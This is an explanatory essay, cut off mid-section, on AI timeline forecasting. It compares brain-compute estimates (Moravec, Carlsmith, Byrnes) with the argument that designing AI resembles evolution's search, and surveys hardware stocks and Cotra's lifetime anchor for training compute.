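# Brain-compute arguments for near-term transformative AI, and the view that training resembles evolution

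## What are the two arguments?

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability. Forecasters most often discuss transformative AI (TAI), which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Many timelines start from the human brain because it is a working example of general intelligence, and scientists can roughly estimate its size and speed.

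Two arguments use the brain in this way to support opposing views of how soon advanced AI will arrive. Defenders of the brain-compute argument estimate how much computation a brain performs, note that computers already do as much or soon will, and conclude that advanced AI is probably near. Defenders of the search argument answer that evolution first had to find the brain's design, which took a vast search. In their view, AI developers who try one design after another are doing the same kind of search.

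### Running, training and designing

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s, the number of operations per second, measures speed. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a day performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The numbers are so large and uncertain that people compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so 10¹⁸ is three orders of magnitude above 10¹⁵.

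The core of a phone's dictation feature is a neural network, which amounts to a long series of multiplications and additions. The network takes in sound as numbers, combines them with many numbers of its own, called parameters, and outputs text. Doing this for a spoken sentence is called *running* the network. If running it takes 10⁹ FLOP for each second of speech, a phone that can do 10¹⁰ FLOP/s keeps up easily.

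Nobody typed those parameters in. *Training* produced them. The network starts with random parameters. A training program feeds it a recording, compares its guess with the correct transcript, and computes a single number for how wrong the guess was, known as the loss. Calculus then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter: whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The program shifts each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next recording. This procedure is gradient descent, and one step of it is

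new parameters = old parameters − η × gradient

where the gradient is the list of slopes and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, describes training as a massive amount of trial and error, a brute-force substitute for step-by-step instructions that nobody knows how to write.

Training also takes much more computation. Suppose the developers have 10,000 hours of recordings, and each second of sound takes about three times as much computation in training as in use, because the corrections must be calculated too. One pass through the recordings then takes about 10¹⁷ FLOP. With that much computation, the phone could transcribe speech continuously for more than three years.

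Someone also had to choose η and the number of layers in the network, because gradient descent learns neither. Settings of this sort are called hyperparameters, and the overall plan of the network is its architecture. *Designing* the dictation program means choosing all of these, along with the learning procedure itself. Developers make some of these choices by reasoning and others by training several versions and keeping the one that transcribes best. Trying many architectures, by hand or automatically, is called architecture search. Fifty full-size trials would take fifty training runs, or 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the developers might instead test their ideas on miniature versions or copy a good design from a published paper, which would take almost no computation. The finished program would be the same either way, so you can infer very little from its size and speed about how much computation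 went into designing it.

Learning and designing form two nested loops. In the inner loop, a single learner learns, as in a training run or a childhood. The outer loop is the search over designs for learners, which for brains was evolution.

### The brain-compute argument

In premise form, the argument is:

1. A computer that performs some number X of FLOP/s does as much computation as a human brain.
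2. Computers of that speed exist, or soon will, at a price that AI developers can pay.
3. A machine that matches the brain's computation can match its abilities, given the right software.
4. The right software will not lag far behind the hardware.

So AI with human abilities, and with it TAI, will probably arrive not long after the hardware does.

In the first premise, a brain-based estimate of X gives a speed that should suffice, though a cleverer design might need less. Joe Carlsmith, in Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares the problem to planning a bridge when only one other bridge is available to study. Counting the bricks in the old bridge shows how many are enough, but not the fewest that would do. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough, but adds that the right software may be very hard to create.

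That qualification matters because premises 1 to 3 don't specify when AI will arrive. They establish only that a suitable program would run on available machines if someone had it. If those premises are true but nobody has the program, there is what forecasters call a hardware overhang, meaning that the hardware for advanced AI exists before the software does. An overhang could last a year or a century, so the argument needs premise 4 to forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

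The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the argument its best-known early form and did try to defend premise 4. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec began with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did a similar job. The retina seems to make about a million detections of edges and motion, ten times a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take about 10⁹ instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated that matching all of it would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec extrapolated the price of computing and expected that much computing power to cost around $1,000 in the 2020s and to be available in home computers before 2030.

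Moravec held that AI software tends to improve as fast as researchers get better machines. Between 1960 and 1990 computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful, but AI researchers, short of money, went on using machines that performed about a million instructions per second. After 1990 the power available to them doubled every year, and programs that read text and recognised speech began to work. Chess also fitted his claim. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about one-thirtieth of the power that Moravec assigned to a brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of a brain to chess.

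This is decent evidence that slow machines had been holding AI back. It is weaker evidence that software arrives on schedule once machines are fast enough, since the examples are all cases in which the software did arrive. Moravec's account of computer chess credits "a handful of good ideas, culled by trial and error" alongside a ten-million-fold increase in the number of move sequences machines could explore. Culling ideas by trial and error is a search over designs, and Moravec did not estimate how much work it took.

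Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and technology writer, later made the same kind of comparison, using a figure of about 10¹⁶ operations per second. Carlsmith points out that both Moravec and Kurzweil saw that hardware alone was not enough and gave further reasons to expect the needed software.

Machine learning made the software objection more specific. A developer needs enough hardware to train a system as well as to run it, and training means running it many times. Carlsmith's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned the board game Go over about five million games. Moravec anticipated part of this in the 1998 paper, which describes supercomputers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own processor, that would do the learning once and copy the results into every robot. Forecasters later began to treat the computation needed for training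 as the main obstacle.

This objection helps the brain-compute argument in one way. Moravec's version of premise 4 is a hunch about how quickly programmers will have ideas. Training turns computation and data into software that nobody could write directly. A forecaster who knows how much training a system needs can therefore estimate at least part of the software timeline by working out when somebody could afford the training run.

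Buck Shlegeris, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an early, compact version of this argument in a talk to a Stanford student group in January 2020. The edited transcript, *My personal cruxes for working on AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020), puts the price of renting servers that match the brain's computation at about $6 an hour, an uncertain guess with no public citation. If that is even roughly right, running costs are not what keeps developers from building human-level AI. Shlegeris expected most of the cost to lie in training, and mentioned estimating it from the computation needed to train a network as big as a human brain or one as big as the human genome. The second estimate comes close to the rival argument, because evolution was adjusting the genome, but the talk does not count the cost of finding a design separately. Shlegeris did not rely much on either calculation,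 and was persuaded most by the growing number of talented young people going into AI research.

### The search argument

The rival argument also has a premise form:

1. A working brain is the product of a search. Evolution tried out an enormous number of nervous systems and kept the ones that served their owners well.
2. AI developers must carry out a comparable search over designs. Architecture search and hyperparameter tuning are their version of it.
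3. Such a search costs far more than running one brain, and far more than one brain's lifetime of learning.

So the fact that computers match the brain's speed says little about when advanced AI will arrive.

The search argument is an objection only to premise 4 of the brain-compute argument. Someone can accept the first three premises, including that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to run a human-level mind and that such machines are cheap, and still expect a long wait. The objection also applies to the repaired version, in which the forecaster budgets for one training run. A newborn's brain already has working wiring and learning rules, so a forecaster who counts only the childhood leaves out the search that produced them, which on this argument took most of the compute.

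*Do confident short timelines make sense?* argues that a very strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas, and that evolution got them by running a very rich search. This version of the argument is harder to dismiss than one about tuning learning rates, because it requires only that the ideas are numerous and hard to find, not that natural selection resembles an engineer's daily work.

An older, optimistic argument also appeals to evolution. It holds that if a blind process could produce human intelligence, clever engineers should be able to do so in the not-too-distant future. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object that observers will always find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, however unlikely that was, so its evolution here is poor evidence that it was easy. If they are right, the amount of computation evolution used might even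 understate the difficulty, since it covers only a search that happened to succeed.

The weak point in the search argument is the word "comparable" in premise 2. It could mean that developers have to find the same sort of thing that evolution found, a design for a good general learner, which is plausible. Or it could mean that finding it will take them a similar amount of search. This is a much stronger claim, because a more efficient method could find the same thing with less search. Premise 3 needs the stronger claim if its support is to come from the amount of search evolution took.

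Carey (2018) rejects the stronger claim in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, and thinks it more likely that human designers will supply most of the learning algorithm themselves, using very little computation compared with simulating evolution. Steven Byrnes makes a related point in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which is that evolution did most of the design work on the brain's algorithm, whereas a hyperparameter search adjusts a few settings in a program that people wrote. If Byrnes is right, the tuning that developers do is a poor substitute for what evolution did. People may do the real design work in their heads, with little computation, or much of it may remain undone.

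### Three costs

Both arguments depend on three quantities. R is the computing speed, in FLOP/s, needed to run a brain-like system. L is the total compute, in FLOP, needed for one lifetime of learning, which is R multiplied by the number of seconds the learner spends growing up. S is the total compute needed to search over designs, conveniently written as S = k × L, where k is the number of lifetimes.

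Carey sets R at 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, the median of a set of published estimates that range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵. Eighteen years is about 5.7 × 10⁸ seconds, so L is roughly 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Using Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s instead would make L a thousand times smaller. For evolution, Carey follows Shulman and Bostrom in imagining a simulation of 10²⁵ neurons over a billion years. The total depends on how much computation each neuron needs, for which Carey's range spans ten orders of magnitude.

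The ratio of evolution's compute to that of one childhood is less uncertain, because the compute per neuron cancels out if it is the same in both. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so evolution used 10¹⁴ times as many, for about 6 × 10⁷ times as long, which makes k about 6 × 10²¹. Other ways of counting give a smaller ratio. In Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, as Epoch AI summarises it, the central estimates for evolution and for a lifetime of learning differ by a factor of about 10¹³.

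AI developers don't have to match evolution's k. If they can find a good design using the compute of ten lifetimes of learning, the search adds one order of magnitude to the total compute required, and the brain-compute argument still holds with a somewhat later date. If they need a billion lifetimes, the search adds nine orders of magnitude, and a computer as fast as the brain is only a small part of what they need.

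## How much computing does a brain do, and do machines already match it?

The brain-compute argument needs a value for R, the speed in FLOP/s that would let a computer do what a human brain does. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating R. Because neurons do not perform floating-point operations, all four methods estimate how much arithmetic would probably be enough to do the same tasks, rather than measuring the brain's speed directly.

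| Method | Starting point | Estimate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Synapses, spikes and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from the retina | Moravec's vision programs | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from the retina | Neural networks that predict retinal cells | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | Image-recognition programs | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The brain's power supply | A ceiling between 10¹⁹ and 7 × 10²¹ |
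| Communication | How fast the brain moves information | From 10¹⁴ or less up to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith relies most on the mechanistic method. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. The second figure is a million times the first, so 10¹⁵ is a best guess within a very wide range.

### Counting synapses and spikes

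A neuron collects signals from other neurons and occasionally sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, along a branching fibre. The branches meet other neurons at junctions called synapses. When a spike reaches a synapse, it triggers the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to spike. The size of this effect depends on the synapse's strength, or weight.

An enormous amount of chemistry goes on inside each cell, and a simulation of all of it would be hopelessly expensive. Carlsmith leaves most of it out on the grounds that a process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by changing the signals that the cell sends to others. A program that gets the signals right can ignore the rest. The count then goes like this:

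1. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, which makes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses.
2. Each synapse receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals per second.
3. Each arrival takes 1 to 100 FLOP to model, which makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The firing rate in step 2 is lower than many people expect. Several older estimates of the brain's computing used an average of 100 spikes per second, a rate some neurons can exceed, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to sustain that average. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and 13 per second would use more than the whole body. He estimated an average of 0.16 spikes per second for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Direct recordings tend to give higher numbers,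 but electrodes pick up the busiest cells most easily and can miss large populations that hardly ever fire. The research group AI Impacts estimated 0.1 to 2 spikes per second, which would double the top of the range in step 2.

The low figure in step 3 counts a single operation, adding the synapse's weight to the running total in the receiving neuron when a spike arrives. The high figure allows for complications. For example, one published model uses 40 FLOP to calculate how a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith more than doubles that to be safe.

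A program must also work out when each neuron fires. The least demanding rule in use sets any negative total to zero and passes the rest on, which takes about 100 FLOP/s per neuron if applied a hundred times a second. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents that flow through a neuron's membrane, are at the high end and take about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For 10¹¹ neurons, the total is again 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Learning probably adds little relative to this range. Gradient descent roughly doubles the computing needed to run a network, and three of the neuroscientists Carlsmith interviewed favoured a figure of about that size for the brain. He also sets aside hormones, electric fields and the brain's non-neuronal cells, since most of these signals are slower, less precise or rarer than spikes, or experts think them less important.

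Carlsmith's estimates for synapses and neurons both run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but this match is poor evidence that either is right. He admits that the high and low ends are neither principled nor independent of one another. He began with one FLOP per spike and added a margin.

The margin could be too small. An estimate based on spikes counts no computation for a synapse while it is idle. Many brain simulations instead update every synapse a thousand times a second, which takes 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. Single neurons may also be more complicated than simple models assume. Beniaguev and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to predict, to the millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron, and the network needed seven layers. Running it takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, so running one for every neuron in the brain would take about 2 ×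 10²¹ FLOP/s. When they removed the effects of one type of chemical receptor from the neuron model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

That is the best evidence for a very high figure, but it is one study, and the researchers thought a smaller network might do the same job. Predicting what something does can also take far more computation than the thing itself performs. For example, forecasting a hurricane takes a supercomputer, even though a hurricane could not be used as one.

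The same point suggests that the whole range may be too high. Suppose engineers who didn't know how computer chips work used the mechanistic method to estimate the speed of Nvidia's V100, an AI chip. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. Counting one FLOP per transistor per tick, they would estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip actually delivers 10¹⁴, so their estimate would be 200,000 times too high. The method could overestimate the brain's computing in a similar way, because neurons are noisy and seem to work in large redundant groups. One study found that about ten variables could describe the activity of local networks with thousands of neurons. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower estimate more convincing than those for a higher one.

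### Scaling up from a part of the brain

The functional method takes a program that already does the job of some part of the brain and scales its computing requirements up to the whole brain. This avoids the question of which details of the brain matter. Moravec's estimate from the retina used this method, and its weakness is that, besides detecting edges and motion, the retina anticipates where a moving object will be, adjusts to changes in light, and signals when an expected flash fails to appear.

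More recently, researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that animals' retinal cells send to the brain in response to natural images. Two such networks use roughly 10⁷ and 10⁸ FLOP/s per cell. The human retina has about a million of these output cells, so modelling them all this way would take 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least 10,000 times Moravec's estimate. The brain is between 1,000 and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares neurons, weight, energy use or synapses. Multiplying by these factors gives the range of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s in the table.

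These figures are weak evidence against the brain-compute argument, because the compute per cell depends heavily on how many cells share it. In the network that uses less compute, nearly all the arithmetic goes into processing the picture, and every cell shares the result. Predicting one cell takes about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, and predicting 2,500 cells takes only about a tenth more. Carlsmith divides the total by 2,500 cells. Had he divided it by the ten or so that a typical experiment records, the figure per cell would have been 200 times as high. The retinal networks are also probably inefficient. This one uses 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s on black-and-white images of 50 by 50 pixels, while EfficientNet-B2, an efficient program for recognising objects, can label ten much larger colour pictures a second with half as much.

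EfficientNet-B2 is also the starting point for an estimate based on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that interprets what the eyes see. On a standard test, the program names the objects in photographs about as well as people do, and at 10¹⁰ FLOP/s it processes ten pictures a second, about the human pace. The estimate also depends on two guesses. In his middle case, Carlsmith supposes that this kind of recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. He also supposes that a program that fully matched human recognition, including odd angles and unfamiliar objects, would need 100 times as much computing as EfficientNet-B2, or 10¹² FLOP/s. If that matches 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain, the whole brain would be equivalent to 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

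He doubts that the first of these guesses has a right answer, and compares it to asking "what fraction of a horse's legs does a wheelbarrow automate?" The visual cortex also takes part in movement, prediction and learning, so no piece of it corresponds to the program. The result is still somewhat useful as a check for gross error. A whole-brain figure well above 10¹⁷ would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 does only about a thousandth of the work of 1% of the first visual area of the cortex.

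### Limits from energy and communication

By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature that is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on at most 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase no more than about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. Adding two 8-bit numbers to get one 8-bit number erases at least 8 bits, so a computer on the brain's power budget could do at most about 10²¹ such additions per second. Present circuits erase some 500 bits per multiplication, which would limit the computer to about 10¹⁹ multiplications per second.

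This would be a firm ceiling on R if the brain worked like an ordinary computer. But a machine can in principle compute without erasing anything, by keeping enough information to run every step backwards, and the energy limit does not cap the FLOP needed to imitate such a machine. Most of the physicists and other experts who discussed this with Carlsmith thought the brain is nothing like such a machine. A typical spike in the cortex releases 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ times kT to pass on effectively one bit. Because the brain uses so much energy per bit, it is probably doing far less computation than the ceiling allows.

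The communication method assumes that a well-designed computer strikes a sensible balance between arithmetic and moving data. Carlsmith's summary for Open Philanthropy gives two estimates based on this method. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised the project, judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100 chip, which suggests that it also computes no faster than the chip, at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts treated each spike arrival as one step along a link in a network and estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ steps per second. Eight leading supercomputers had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each step per second, a ratio that gives the brain 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The two estimates are at least a hundredfold apart, and Carlsmith did not vet either of them.

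### Would one graphics card be enough?

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, reworked the mechanistic estimate and got a lower figure. He asked how much computing it would take to run an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that does science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann, about three years after people learn how to build one. By then its makers would have had time to make it more efficient. He gave a 75% chance that a single gaming PC of January 2023, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run such an AI at human speed.

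Byrnes prefers 10¹⁴ synapses to 10¹⁵, because the higher count treats every neuron as if it were as richly connected as those in the cortex. He also prefers 0.1 spikes per second to 1, which gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ spike arrivals per second, and he thinks one FLOP is enough for each. He argues that a programmer who understood the brain's learning method would write it directly for the chip instead of imitating neurons, and that this would reduce the computation by perhaps another factor of 100. So he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound. The RTX 4090 graphics card is rated at slightly less than that, 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

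In December 2025 Byrnes added an analogy from video games. The Super Nintendo console of 1990 ran at about 3 megahertz. Reproducing its behaviour perfectly on a PC required a machine about 1,000 times as fast, but less faithful programs ran the same games well enough on 25-megahertz PCs in the 1990s. If a brain is like the console, most of the computing needed to simulate neurons is spent on details that make no difference to thinking.

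The example shows that a saving of this kind is possible, but not how large it would be for a brain, and Byrnes says he has no justification for the figure of 100. If a spike arrival takes about 1 FLOP, his bound of 10¹⁴ FLOP/s holds without the saving. If it takes 100 FLOP, then 10¹⁴ arrivals per second require 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and the bound holds only with the saving. Without it, the gaming PC would be too slow by a factor of about 100.

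Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were far less optimistic at the time. Their median forecast, out of 108, was that running a human-level AI would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s five years after the first one was built. Byrnes suspects that they were imagining today's methods on a larger scale. His own list of doubts begins with the similar possibility that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and make up for it with more computing power.

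### Sparsity, memory and bandwidth

Critics of the single-card estimate make the more practical objection that a graphics card reaches its rated speed only on the work it is built for, which is multiplying large, full grids of numbers. In the brain, most possible connections between neurons do not exist, and most of those that exist are idle at any moment. A program can store the missing connections as zeros and multiply by them anyway, but this wastes a great deal of arithmetic. If only one in ten places in the grid holds a real synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses need a grid of 10¹⁵ places. Going through that grid 100 times a second takes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, or about 1,200 RTX 4090s.

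A program that skips the zeros is also slowed by moving data, because chips keep most of their data in memory separate from the circuits that do the arithmetic. Jacob Cannell, an independent writer on AI hardware whom Byrnes quotes, points out that graphics chips of about 2022 could do up to 10¹⁵ simple operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second. A chip therefore has to use each byte about a thousand times to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. This problem hardly arises in the brain, because a synapse both stores the weight and applies it.

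At one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, the weights of a brain-sized network would fill 10¹⁴ bytes. Just storing them would take more than 4,000 RTX 4090 cards, which hold 24 billion bytes each, or 1,250 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, which hold 80 billion bytes each.

Byrnes replies that the brain stores far less than that. He estimates that about a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of information a large language model also stores, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about celebrities, and that this information would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold about 10 gigabytes, which the graphics card could read 100 times a second. In 2024 he raised this to "up to 100 gigabytes" after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who was said to have memorised at least 9,000 books, but he kept his headline probabilities. At 100 gigabytes, the data would no longer fit in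 the card's own memory, and even if it did, reading it once would take a tenth of a second.

Critics reply that the amount of knowledge in a brain and the size of the circuit that uses it are different things. Compressed information usually takes more computation to use, so the brain's bulky storage may reduce the arithmetic it needs. Byrnes tested this by comparing the brain with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. If the cortex does 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and a tenth of it handles language and concepts, a thought that lasts 0.3 seconds takes 3 × 10¹² FLOP. He estimated that one forward and one backward pass through GPT-3 take 3 × 10¹¹ FLOP in total, a tenth as much, so the brain's storage does not seem to save it any arithmetic.

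This comparison is less certain than it sounds. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, and the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter for a forward and a backward pass gives about 10¹² FLOP, which reduces the advantage to a factor of three. Nobody knows, also, whether one pass through GPT-3 accomplishes as much as a human thought.

Running many copies of an AI together removes much of the memory problem. If a thousand copies share one set of weights, the chips can use each weight a thousand times per fetch, which is about enough to keep them busy. This fits Cannell's proposal, in the discussion of *Brain Efficiency*, that people who understood what is still unknown about the brain could train a brain-sized network as a population of about 1,000 agents on about 1,000 graphics chips. The objection is therefore serious for someone who hopes to run a single brain-sized AI at home, but a company with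 a data centre can get around it as long as the copies don't each need to rewrite their own weights as they learn.

### Is the brain too efficient to match?

Cannell is also known for arguing that the brain is close to the practical limits of efficiency for hardware of its kind, but he still thinks computers already match its computing power. His thousand chips would use about a megawatt, or one kilowatt per agent. That is about 100 times the power of a brain, but only ten times that of a whole human body. He thinks the difference hardly matters, because people cost tens of thousands of times more to employ than the energy they run on. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, each agent's electricity would cost ten cents an hour. He thinks the main thing missing is knowledge of the algorithms.

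The premise that the brain is close to the physical limits of energy efficiency is open to dispute. A single spike releases far more energy than the minimum that Landauer's principle sets for erasing a bit. Byrnes adds that a nerve fibre uses energy along its whole length to carry a bit from one end to the other, even though moving a bit does not erase it. A defender of the premise can answer that every real machine uses energy to send signals through its wiring, so Landauer's minimum is the wrong standard. Even so, how efficient the brain looks depends on how much computing it does, which is itself disputed. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts, it does about 50 times as much arithmetic per joule as a one-kilowatt chip that also performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If it performs only 10¹³ FLOP/s, that chip is twice as efficient as the brain.

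The brain's energy efficiency matters little to whether the hardware exists, because electricity is cheap compared with labour. It matters more to how far chips can still improve, though some writers deny that it has any bearing on forecasts.

### Counting the hardware in brains

The H100, released in 2022, does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on the dense arithmetic that suits it. Newer chips are faster, but analysts still use it as a unit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI counted the AI chips sold by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei and found a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, or about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) puts Google DeepMind at roughly 1 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

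Dividing these speeds by the low, middle and high values of the mechanistic range gives the number of brains that they match:

| If a brain needs | One H100 | Google DeepMind | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ FLOP/s | 100 | 100 to 250 million | 1.5 billion |
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 1 | 1 to 2.5 million | 15 million |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 0.01 | 10,000 to 25,000 | 150,000 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled during 2025, and another year at that rate would bring it to about 45 million H100-equivalents.

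These counts all use rated speed, which real programs seldom reach. Memory is a tighter limit. If every H100-equivalent had 80 gigabytes of memory, as an H100 does, the world's chips could hold about 12,000 separate networks of 10¹⁴ bytes, each with its own memories. At Byrnes's figure of 100 gigabytes per brain, they could hold 12 million.

None of these corrections undermines the second premise of the brain-compute argument, that fast enough computers exist and developers can afford them. If a brain needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, matching it takes a hundred H100s, a small purchase for a company that has a million. The premise becomes doubtful only near the top of Carlsmith's range of estimates. If a brain needs 10²¹ FLOP/s, all the world's AI chips in January 2026 could match only 15 brains, and a developer like DeepMind could match one or two. Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that a brain needs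 more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, so a large developer could very likely match a brain's computing power today.

Having a computer as fast as a brain does not mean that anyone knows how to design a system that works like one, or could train it. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at a million FLOP/s per neuron, simulating the worm's nervous system would take only about 3 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, far less than a phone can do. Yet when Carlsmith wrote his report in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions.

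## Is one lifetime of learning enough to train an AI?

People need decades of learning before they can do science or run a company. The lifetime anchor is the assumption that training TAI would take about as much computation as a brain does in that time, after an adjustment for developers' less efficient methods. It gives the lowest estimate of training compute in the brain-compute argument.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered an intelligent person who takes about 32 years, or 10⁹ seconds, to get from birth to peak productivity. If the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, that comes to

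10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 10⁹ s = 10²⁴ FLOP.

Counting only the first 18 years of life would reduce the total by less than half. The assumed speed of the brain matters far more, since Carlsmith's mechanistic range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s gives totals from 10²² to 10²⁶ FLOP.

This was cheap by the standards of 2020. DeepMind had recently used about 10²³ FLOP to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and Cotra put the cost at around $1 million. At that rate, the compute for a human lifetime of learning would cost $10 million. Cotra did not think $10 million would buy TAI. She multiplied the total by about 1,000, and even then gave the hypothesis only about a 5% probability.

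### Why multiply by a thousand?

One of Cotra's reasons was that AI systems had trained on many lifetimes' worth of data without coming close to being transformative. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). A person would need about 100 billion seconds to read that much, or 100 lifetimes of reading without sleep. AlphaStar played for about 10,000 lifetimes, and OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, for 200.

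Larger networks also need more data, because they have more parameters to set. Cotra had already assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's FLOP/s. A network ten times as large does ten times as much arithmetic for each second of experience and needs roughly ten times as much experience, so training it takes about a hundred times as much computation.

Cotra also used Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions tended to use 10 to 1,000 times as much energy to run, but 1,000 to 100,000 times as much to manufacture. Cotra thought a brain's FLOP/s was more like the energy needed to run an artifact, and a lifetime's FLOP more like the energy needed to make it, which suggested applying the larger penalty to the lifetime estimate.

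Finally, babies may start with some knowledge of what faces look like, how languages work or how objects move. Developers would have to find out by trial and error how to build this knowledge into a model, or pay for extra training so that the model could learn it.

Cotra admits that she chose the factor of 1,000 somewhat arbitrarily. Her distribution around it has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude, with a longer tail toward higher compute. If the lifetime anchor is the right one, her distribution gives a 50% chance that 10²⁷ FLOP or less would be enough.

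### Why had nobody bought it already?

Because its range was so wide, the hypothesis implied a substantial probability that less computation than AlphaStar's would be enough to train TAI, and a large probability that a run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would be enough. Cotra counted this as strong evidence against the hypothesis, because many companies could have afforded such a run and TAI would have repaid the money many times over, yet nobody had produced it. This is an efficient-market argument, which holds that when a large profit is available, someone has usually taken it already. The hypothesis also implied that investors were greatly undervaluing AI companies, and that AI's contribution to the economy could jump directly from hundreds of billions of dollars a year to hundreds of trillions.

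To allow for this, Cotra cut off the low end of the distribution. She set the probability of anything below 10²³ FLOP to about zero, since AlphaStar had used that much, and left the probabilities above 10²⁷ FLOP unchanged. Between those points, she kept a quarter of the original probability at 10²⁴ FLOP, half at 10²⁵ and three quarters at 10²⁶. The cut removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability, and she counted the loss against the hypothesis as a whole.

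Later events suggest she trusted the market a little too much. OpenAI trained GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, with about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Internazionale's *Perché addestrare l'intelligenza artificiale richiede tanti calcoli e tanta energia* (2026). At AlphaStar's price per FLOP, that run would have cost about $26 million. ChatGPT was not TAI, but it was worth far more than $26 million, and several companies could have paid for such a run in 2019. They presumably didn't because they did not know how well it would work.

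Cotra's other doubts came from how neural networks scale. She estimates training compute by multiplying three numbers: the model's FLOP per second of experience, the seconds of experience in each data point, and the number of data points. The second number, called the horizon length, is how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse.

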